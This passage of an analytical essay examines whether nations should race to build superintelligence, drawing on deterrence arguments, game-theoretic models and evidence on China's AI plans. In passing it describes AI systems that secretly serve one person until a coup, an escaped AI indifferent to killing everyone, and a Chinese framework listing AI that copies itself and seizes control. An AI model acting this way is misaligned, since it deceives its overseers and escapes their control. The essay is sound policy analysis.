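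Amodei is not sure that deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He thinks AI might find ways to detect submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. His better reply is that a country might lose its independence without facing an obvious attack. If propaganda and surveillance slowly gave a foreign government control of its politics, there might be no moment at which nuclear retaliation made sense. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wants, and expects more distrust and division instead. But a rival might need only to blackmail or deceive a few officials, and Fearon admits he does not know what a country could do against an AI that could do this to its leaders.

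Part of their disagreement is about how much speculation to allow. Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, every defence fails by assumption. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as predicting which way an army will march when its general decides by privately tossing a coin. This approach is useful, but it cannot rule out weapons that nobody has thought of yet, on which Aschenbrenner's case partly relies.

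A country might need years to build new submarines or hide more missiles, and these defences might come too late if its rival went through decades of weapons development in that time. But decoys and isolated computers do not require superintelligence, and governments can start on them now. Fearon makes a strong case that no careful leader would attempt a disarming strike against a prepared nuclear power. His case is weaker if the attacking leader is willing to lose a few cities, or if the target waits too long to prepare.

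### From an idea to an army

An automated scientist might design a superb weapon in a day, but people would still have to build it and train an army to use it. Fearon points out that this takes thousands of small decisions, many involving organisations with different aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the debate coach and commentator Stefan Bauschard asks why a small lead in AI models should matter more than manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances.

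Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem of production is that robots could build the factories. But someone would first have to build enough robots, and mines, power stations and machine tools would limit how fast their numbers grew. Organisational delays might shrink more quickly, because an army of machines needs little human training. The fastest routes to domination use equipment that already exists. Hackers can attack today's computers without a new factory, and better software can improve drones that an army already owns.

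Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in a conventional war once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Before then, a state that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own might win a battle very quickly, though he does not know whether that is realistic. If it is, a state with a lead in AI could suddenly win a local victory long before it could dominate another great power.

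### If losing means something less than domination

Even if Fearon is right that no rival could conquer a nuclear-armed country, losing the race could make that country poorer, less secure and less free to act. These losses differ from one another and from domination.

Economic dependence is the most likely route from a lead in AI to domination. If two economies started out the same size, and the winner's grew by 20 per cent a year while the loser's grew by 3 per cent, the winner's would be about 4.6 times as large after ten years. The loser might also have to buy its AI from the winner, who could raise the price, attach political conditions or cut off the supply. Amodei's coalition would work partly in this way, by making it attractive to join and disadvantageous to stay out. But a dependent country could still become richer than it is today if the winner sold it better medicines and cheaper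 goods, and it could keep developing its own AI.

A rival with better AI might use cyberattacks to do a great deal of damage to a country without conquering it or provoking nuclear retaliation. A government can threaten such retaliation if an enemy tries to destroy its power grid, but nobody would believe the same threat over stolen secrets or a few days of disrupted banking. Fearon expects that AI good enough to find every weakness in a computer system would also help defenders repair them, so how the losing country fared would depend heavily on how soon it had similar tools.

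Coercion and limited war would mainly threaten other countries. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI could similarly help a state seize territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons. AI might also help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. America would lose influence if it could no longer protect its partners, but it would remain independent. For countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally, a rival's lead might mean domination, even if Fearon is right about the great powers.

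Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that losing would be much less bad if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because it could not dominate all the other countries together and they might catch up. This greatly weakens the case for taking risks to win. In Katzke and Futerman's example, with both projects equally dangerous, America should race only if it thinks extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as losing. A government might believe that if losing meant permanent domination, but it would be strange to believe it if losing meant economic dependence.

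The same example shows how confident a government must be in a decisive advantage before racing makes sense. Suppose it thinks extinction is twice as bad as domination, and dependence and the other lesser losses together are a tenth as bad as domination. It should then race only if it is more than about 88 per cent sure that a Chinese superintelligence under human control would lead to domination. If it thinks the chance is one in five, extinction is about seven times as bad as the expected loss from such a superintelligence, and holding back is clearly better.

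If a rival were certain to build an equally dangerous superintelligence, even a small economic loss would be a reason to race. Otherwise, the lesser losses are a reason for cheaper measures, such as protecting computer networks, keeping enough domestic computing power and using AI widely in the economy. None of these requires a country to build superintelligence first.

Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken the fear that AI will kill everyone, but to a lesser degree. An escaped AI might face some of the same delays as an army, but nuclear retaliation would not deter it. If it wanted to kill everyone, it would not need to leave cities, factories or a loyal population intact. Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems with aims of their own, so his defence of deterrence does not show that such systems would be safe.

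### Domination by the winner's own rulers

Katzke and Futerman warn that the winner's rulers could also overpower their own citizens. The rulers would not need a decisive advantage to do this, because citizens have no nuclear deterrent. An AI much weaker than one that could defeat China or the United States might be enough.

Amodei fears that a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. AI could also read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project might seize power with AI systems loyal to that one person. Those systems could appear to serve the public until the coup.

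Elections and courts make this less likely in a democracy, but do not prevent it. Amodei ranks the Chinese government as the greatest threat and democracies with advanced AI second. He also lists AI companies, including by implication his own, Anthropic, because they control the models and can reach huge numbers of users. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

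Amodei argues that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should not use these weapons against their own people. He wants the law to stop officials from buying citizens' private data in bulk. He also thinks anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, and that AI companies should divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do.

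These safeguards would have to be in place before anyone could use AI to seize power, because a government that can safely ignore a court order has little reason to follow it. An off switch controlled by judges would help only if the weapons obeyed it. Better alignment methods could make them more likely to obey, but could also give a usurper a more reliable army. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted would pose no risk of losing control, but it would be the ideal tool for a tyrant. For this reason, Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to recognise legitimate authority instead of blindly following orders. Engineers would then have to decide in advance which authority is legitimate, and make sure that nobody secretly changed that decision.

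Preventing a foreign victory would not be enough to protect people from this kind of rule. Amodei describes a world like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers keep one another in check while each represses its own population. He still thinks democracies are much less likely to abuse superintelligence, so he wants them to lead. Fearon is more doubtful that AI could have the most extreme powers people attribute to it. If it could, he writes, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government.

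## Whether rivals are trapped into racing

Many people who fear superintelligence still think governments cannot avoid racing to build it. They argue that each government might prefer that nobody built it, but neither can risk stopping while the other continues. Whether they are right depends mainly on what a country should do if it expects its rival to hold back. If it should still race, the two countries are trapped, but if it should hold back too, they could stop together, provided each trusted the other to do so.

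### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as two different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better and country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

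| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race either way, and so should B. Both end up with 1, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 is enough to create one:

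| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still race if B races, but it now does better by holding back if B holds back. Both countries racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

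Making a race more dangerous for everyone does not necessarily turn the first game into the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum began with a payoff of 2 for joint racing and lowered it to 1 because of the risks. That makes the race worse for both countries but gives neither a reason to stop. Which game they are in depends on how a country fares if it races while its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure whether a country should race even against a racing rival, and that their numbers may understate the case against racing if extinction is much worse than a rival's victory.

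A model can also produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the danger that might make a country stop. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition, so every country races. The paper ignores misalignment here because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. But if the defeat would come from a rival's superintelligence, both dangers arrive when someone builds superintelligence.

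### How much a country gains by racing alone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post that a philosophy teacher published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, works out when racing alone is worthwhile. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −d to both. A country that races alone wins safely unless it loses control, so its expected payoff is

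(1 − risk) × 1 − risk × d

Racing while a rival holds back has an expected payoff below 0, the payoff for joint restraint, when the risk of disaster is greater than 1/(1 + d), where d is how bad a disaster is relative to how good winning is. Above that level of risk the game is a trust dilemma, and below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The dividing line is a 50 per cent risk if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

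It was written partly in reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and anyone who attacks it can expect retaliation. Ash thinks building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. In Ash's view, restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 per cent only for someone who thinks the harm of killing everyone is no greater than the benefit of winning.

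A country that races against a restrained rival cannot lose to it, so, as the post notes, how bad losing would be does not affect the dividing line. It does affect how much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the risk is 20 per cent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62 per cent sure. When the risk is barely above 10 per cent, it needs to be almost certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner objects that any agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. Since holding back can require this much trust, his objection is still serious in a trust dilemma.

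Whether a government should race also depends on what it would gain by winning. A government that wanted only to stay independent would gain nothing from a safe win, because it would also stay independent if nobody built superintelligence. Any risk would therefore make it a mistake for that government to race when its rivals did not. A government that wanted supremacy, or quick cures for disease, might accept some risk to get them. One reader of the post added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which could make that leader keener to win than the country's interests would justify.

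### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want to race and conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They grant that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. They assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival, not expansion. On these assumptions, they argue, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

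The danger of war follows most directly, since China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no rival to beat.
- America might hide its project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
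- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because if China cannot keep up by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which makes loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite the threat to the winner's own democracy as a further risk, and conclude that a state should not build superintelligence if it believes its rival will not.

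The paper's printed payoff table does not match this conclusion. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives a country 2 for holding back while its rival races, but only 1 for racing too. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and the countries would not need to trust each other. The text describes a different game, so two cells were probably swapped by mistake. If they are swapped back, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

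Katzke and Futerman claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work, but this holds only if racing is very dangerous. In their illustrative example, America runs a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it races, and fears Chinese domination as much as losing control. Holding back is then better only if America is at least 90 per cent sure that China will not build a superintelligence. If the dangers of war and domestic tyranny raised the total risk of racing to 60 per cent, America would need to be only 40 per cent sure.

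The argument has a larger gap. Most of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe come from two countries racing each other, but whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on what happens to a country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back. That country would be in less of a hurry, so it would probably be less likely to lose control of the technology. The risk of war would not fall in the same way, because a restrained rival that discovered the project would have a strong reason to attack it. Domestic power would be no less concentrated. The argument may therefore still hold, but it relies more on war and concentrated power than on loss of control.

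### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues put the choice into a mathematical model to find out when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The outcome depends on four quantities:

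- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck and ignorance can outweigh an advantage in capability or speed.

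When W is 1, a state loses 1 from domination and 1 + C from catastrophe, compared with a safe win. So C is k − 1, where k is how many times worse extinction is than domination.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent and its chance of a safe win to 69.5 per cent. Racing therefore adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of a safe win, but creates a 12.3 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6.

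If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of a safe victory by 24.3 percentage points. It lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. Pausing is then better only if C is above about 8.9. So both states race when C is below 1.6, and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, which correspond to a k of 2.6 and 9.9, each state does what it expects the other to do.

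A gap in capability changes the picture, as these results from the paper's formulas show:

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both race or both pause | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | Depends on trust | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | Depends on trust | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | C above 3.6 |

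Roussel and colleagues call these four situations Preemption (both race), Trust, Safe Harmony (both pause) and Subversion (only the laggard races). Subversion occurs because a strong leader can pause and still expect to win, while the laggard's best hope is to cut corners.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. At equal capability, lowering the prize W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two limits on C from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. With W at 1 and the uncertainty σ at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 2.2.

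The weakest part of the model is its definition of a pause. A state that pauses runs no risk but can still win, and if both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. This describes a slow and perfectly careful race, since nobody would win in a true moratorium. It also seems optimistic to assume that enough patience would reduce the risk to zero.

This explains an apparent conflict with Katzke and Futerman. The states in their model think domination is as bad as extinction, so C is 0, and at that value Roussel and colleagues' equally capable states always race. But Katzke and Futerman's states remain independent if neither builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state still has a 50 per cent chance of being dominated if both pause, so pausing protects them much less.

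If pausing meant stopping completely, a state that raced alone would be certain to win the race, and its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. If it valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between domination and a safe win, it would be tempted to race only when C was below about 2.3. If it valued such a world at 0.8, that threshold for C would fall to about 0.3. A state content with the world as it is should therefore find a joint moratorium more attractive than the published model suggests.

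But stopping alone would become pointless, because the rival would still build superintelligence with the same 15 per cent risk. The state that stopped would lose the race without making anyone safer, so a state's best reply to a racing rival would be to race, however large C was.

### How a shared catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on that last result. Two players compete to deploy superintelligence first. If the superintelligence is safe, the winner takes nearly everything, and if it is unsafe, both players suffer equally.

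For example, suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying it reduces the winner's payoff by 1, and there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each player's payoff by 100. Deploying first has an expected value of 8.5 − 15 − 1, or −7.5, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −15. Each player therefore prefers to go first, even though both would be better off with the 0 they would get if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe reduced each payoff by 1,000 instead, the values would be −142.5 and −150. Going first would still be better by 7.5, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.

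Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. In this example, a player afraid of coming second would deploy for any prize above about 1.2. Without a rival, it would deploy only for a prize of at least 18.8, or about 178 if the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without deterring the players.

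Tan gets a different result from Roussel and colleagues because Tan assumes that players choose only between deploying first and letting the rival deploy. Neither option is compared with a future in which nobody deploys, so the cost of a catastrophe cancels out, just as k does when a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous superintelligence. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. If the rival might still stop, the cost of a catastrophe matters again, because restraint could prevent one.

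Both results could be true at different times. Two governments might be able to stop while superintelligence is still years away, but be in Tan's situation once each believes the other is weeks from deployment. Tan expects verification to be most useful early. Near the end, learning that a rival is about to succeed could make a government deploy an unsafe system first.

The disagreement matters for predicting how states would react to a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan predicts that the accident would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, the same accident could persuade both governments that C was high enough to justify stopping. Tan notes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. This is weak evidence, since leaders may have disbelieved the warnings, or believed them and expected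 their rivals to carry on.

Tan prefers remedies that change the payoffs. One is to make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, but the ideal deposit would be twice the loss each player would suffer in a global catastrophe, a sum nobody could pay. Another is to split the prize between winner and loser. With equal shares, neither would have a reason to hurry. In the example, the loser would need about 48 per cent to remove the suicide region. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could stop it.

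### When cooperation could last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), applies the prisoner's dilemma to the United States and China. In its model, exactly one country develops AGI. Each country chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from loss of control, war and misuse.

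Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. That extra chance is worth 30. If the expected harm from catastrophe, which both countries share, is below 30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 30, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, here a trust dilemma. With a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected harm reaches 30 when a catastrophe is twice as bad as coming first is good.

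If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer the shared harm whether or not the other accelerates too, so accelerating is always the better reply. Tan's cancellation therefore also appears in RAND's model, but only when the rival is already racing. Even an enormous shared harm makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. A country can now promise restraint and threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Suppose the shared cost is only 10, so that a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. Until AGI arrives, joint restraint earns each country 3 a round, joint racing earns 2, and a country that cheats earns 5 in the round it cheats. By the report's formula, the threat sustains restraint as long as AGI has less than about a one in three chance of arriving in each round.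 Above that, the race is too likely to end soon for the threat of later punishment to deter cheating.

The longer game can therefore support cooperation even when a single decision would not, but only if AGI does not seem imminent, the advantage of coming first is not too large, and careful development earns more in the meantime than a joint race. Each country must also be able to detect cheating, as must the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The earnings condition may be hard to meet if faster progress brings in more customers and investment.

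*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, offers less hope that repeated play will help. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of AGI to more countries. Both RAND papers find that a large enough shared risk can make agreement possible, but they disagree about whether repeated play helps.

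### Why beliefs count more than the true payoffs

Governments act on the danger they believe exists, so if the true value of C is 20 but both governments think it is 1, they will race. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. Both papers list these assumptions as limitations.

If each country has its own C, Roussel and colleagues' formulas can model a race in which only one side is afraid. In this example, the countries are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

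| A's belief about C | B's belief about C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| 5 | 1 | Both race |
| 10 | 5 | Both pause |
| 10 | 1 | A pauses, B races |

A moderately worried country races if its rival is unworried. A very worried country pauses whatever its rival does. A moderately worried rival then pauses too, but an unworried one still races. When country A pauses and country B races, B has an 82 per cent chance of winning, and A's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, even a very worried country would race against an unworried rival.

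How a worried government should act therefore depends on its rival's beliefs. If the rival is also worried, the government should reassure it that it will keep to an agreement. If the rival is not worried, reassurance will not help, because the rival would race even against a partner it trusted completely. The government must first convince it of the danger, which may be difficult because the rival could easily suspect that the warnings are meant to slow it down.

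Mistaken beliefs about a rival's fears can be just as harmful. Suppose both countries put C at 5, but A thinks B puts it at 1. A expects B to race, so it races too. B sees this and races in response, which seems to confirm A's belief. Each may keep believing that the other never wanted to stop. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

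Such mistakes are more likely with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, its capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that governments might act on rumours that a rival was months from AGI.

Rivals can race openly even when racing is in nobody's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities pull them in is a poor reason to want the biggest one. Grace worries that people use the importance of winning to justify great risks to others and to give up on coordination. If enough officials believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they may act as though they were, even if their real interests would let them stop.

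Beliefs about who is more careful can also speed up a race. In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if both players are equally likely to cause one. A player who thinks its own superintelligence would be safer has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player who believed its own system was 85 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 per cent would gain another 10 by going first. Tan finds this reasoning in the statements of Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, but each has a stronger reason to hurry if they believe it, and that reason grows the more they fear a catastrophe.

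Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, though they accept that there currently seems to be little room for one. They cite open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. In American polls, 61 per cent of respondents said that AI threatens humanity, and 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence that concern has spread among researchers and the American public, but much weaker evidence about governments, which can sign a declaration of concern without giving up any chance of winning. Even strong fears in America would not by themselves make an unworried rival stop.

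## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for racing depends heavily on what China would do if the United States held back, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to race.

### Three contests called "the AI race"

Countries can compete to build superintelligence first, to have the best chips and AI models, or to make the most use of AI in their economies and armies. Better chips help with all of these, but a country can win one contest and lose another. China could use models a year older than America's in its factories and still gain more from AI than America does, without trying to build superintelligence.

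People who fear losing the race are usually thinking of superintelligence, because only that could bring a sudden decisive advantage. American officials often mean something else. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is a contest for customers. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, so even America has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

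### What China's plans and companies aim for

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China's most comprehensive AI strategy is now the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which is mainly about adoption. The State Council wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer reports that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

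China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI and commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is cautious wording for a technology that would supposedly determine which country dominates the world. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the English sense of a machine that matches people at everything. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The armed forces want AI too, and a 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare", but an army can use AI widely without building superintelligence.

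The government's actions mostly fit these documents. It has not centralized the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to the latest Stanford AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Private investment is an incomplete measure for China, where the state and its banks pay for a lot of industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment.

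Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. He described three stages: AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu also say they want to build AGI.

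Chinese researchers disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will be enough. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. If Chinese leaders listen to them, they have less reason to put all their resources into huge data centres.

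### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story. Others may be exaggerating, and many of them stand to gain from government contracts, investment or looser regulation.

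Transformer's article, which one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote, gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

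Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence could make itself true. If American leaders announce that they are racing for global dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing, whatever they wanted before. The claim also weakens the position of people in China who favor caution. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the declaration of a race for dominance in the first line of America's new AI plan made it very hard to argue for safety measures.

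Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes how, in July, Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, posted the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. A government would be unlikely to let a company give away its best models if it thought they were about to bring it a decisive advantage.

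### The best case against them

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. China's official plans are also weaker evidence against a race than they seem, because America has no official plan to build superintelligence either. American companies are trying to build it while their government talks about market share. If ambitious companies are enough to put America in the race, Alibaba's roadmap should be enough to put China in it too.

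China could also have a secret programme, as America did in 1942, but a project large enough to win would be hard to hide, and China does not have many chips to spare for one.

A better objection is that intentions can change much faster than capabilities. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later; he did not claim that it was already racing. The Chinese authorities have reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that they already regard AI as a matter of national security. China may also be spending little because it has few advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese developers when they have so few chips. If the shortage is the main reason for their restraint,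 that restraint might end once Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

A company that keeps copying what the leader did several months earlier could build superintelligence without aiming for it, soon after the leader does. But such a company would slow down if the leader stopped, so this danger is a much better argument for stopping than for racing.

The evidence suggests that, as of late 2026, the Chinese state is not running a crash programme to build superintelligence. We know much less about what it would do if it became convinced that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. The chance of China building superintelligence would probably be low if America held back for a year, but it could become high if America held back alone for ten years, because Chinese companies would probably keep going.

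### How Chinese officials and scientists talk about losing control

A government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to hold back, and Chinese officials mention this fear. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and of systems slipping out of human control. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the possibility that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for it to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

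Official statements about "controllable" technology are ambiguous, because Chinese officials also use the word for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, and a one-party state has obvious reasons to control what chatbots tell people. The safety framework is clearer evidence of concern about losing control of AI, because it describes an AI that seeks power for itself. But it is guidance for companies and does not require anyone to stop.

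In March 2024, Yao and several other prominent Chinese researchers signed a joint statement with Western colleagues in Beijing, agreeing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The final stage of Alibaba's roadmap is an AI that improves itself, so at least some of China's leading scientists want limits on what one of its largest companies hopes to build.

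Concern clearly grew between 2023 and 2025, but a further change in 2026 is harder to show. That spring, two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington to discuss international cooperation on AI, around the time the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as expressing concern about the risks. Public statements of concern are weak evidence of restraint in either country, since American companies have warned of extinction for years while building more powerful models.

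### How far ahead is America?

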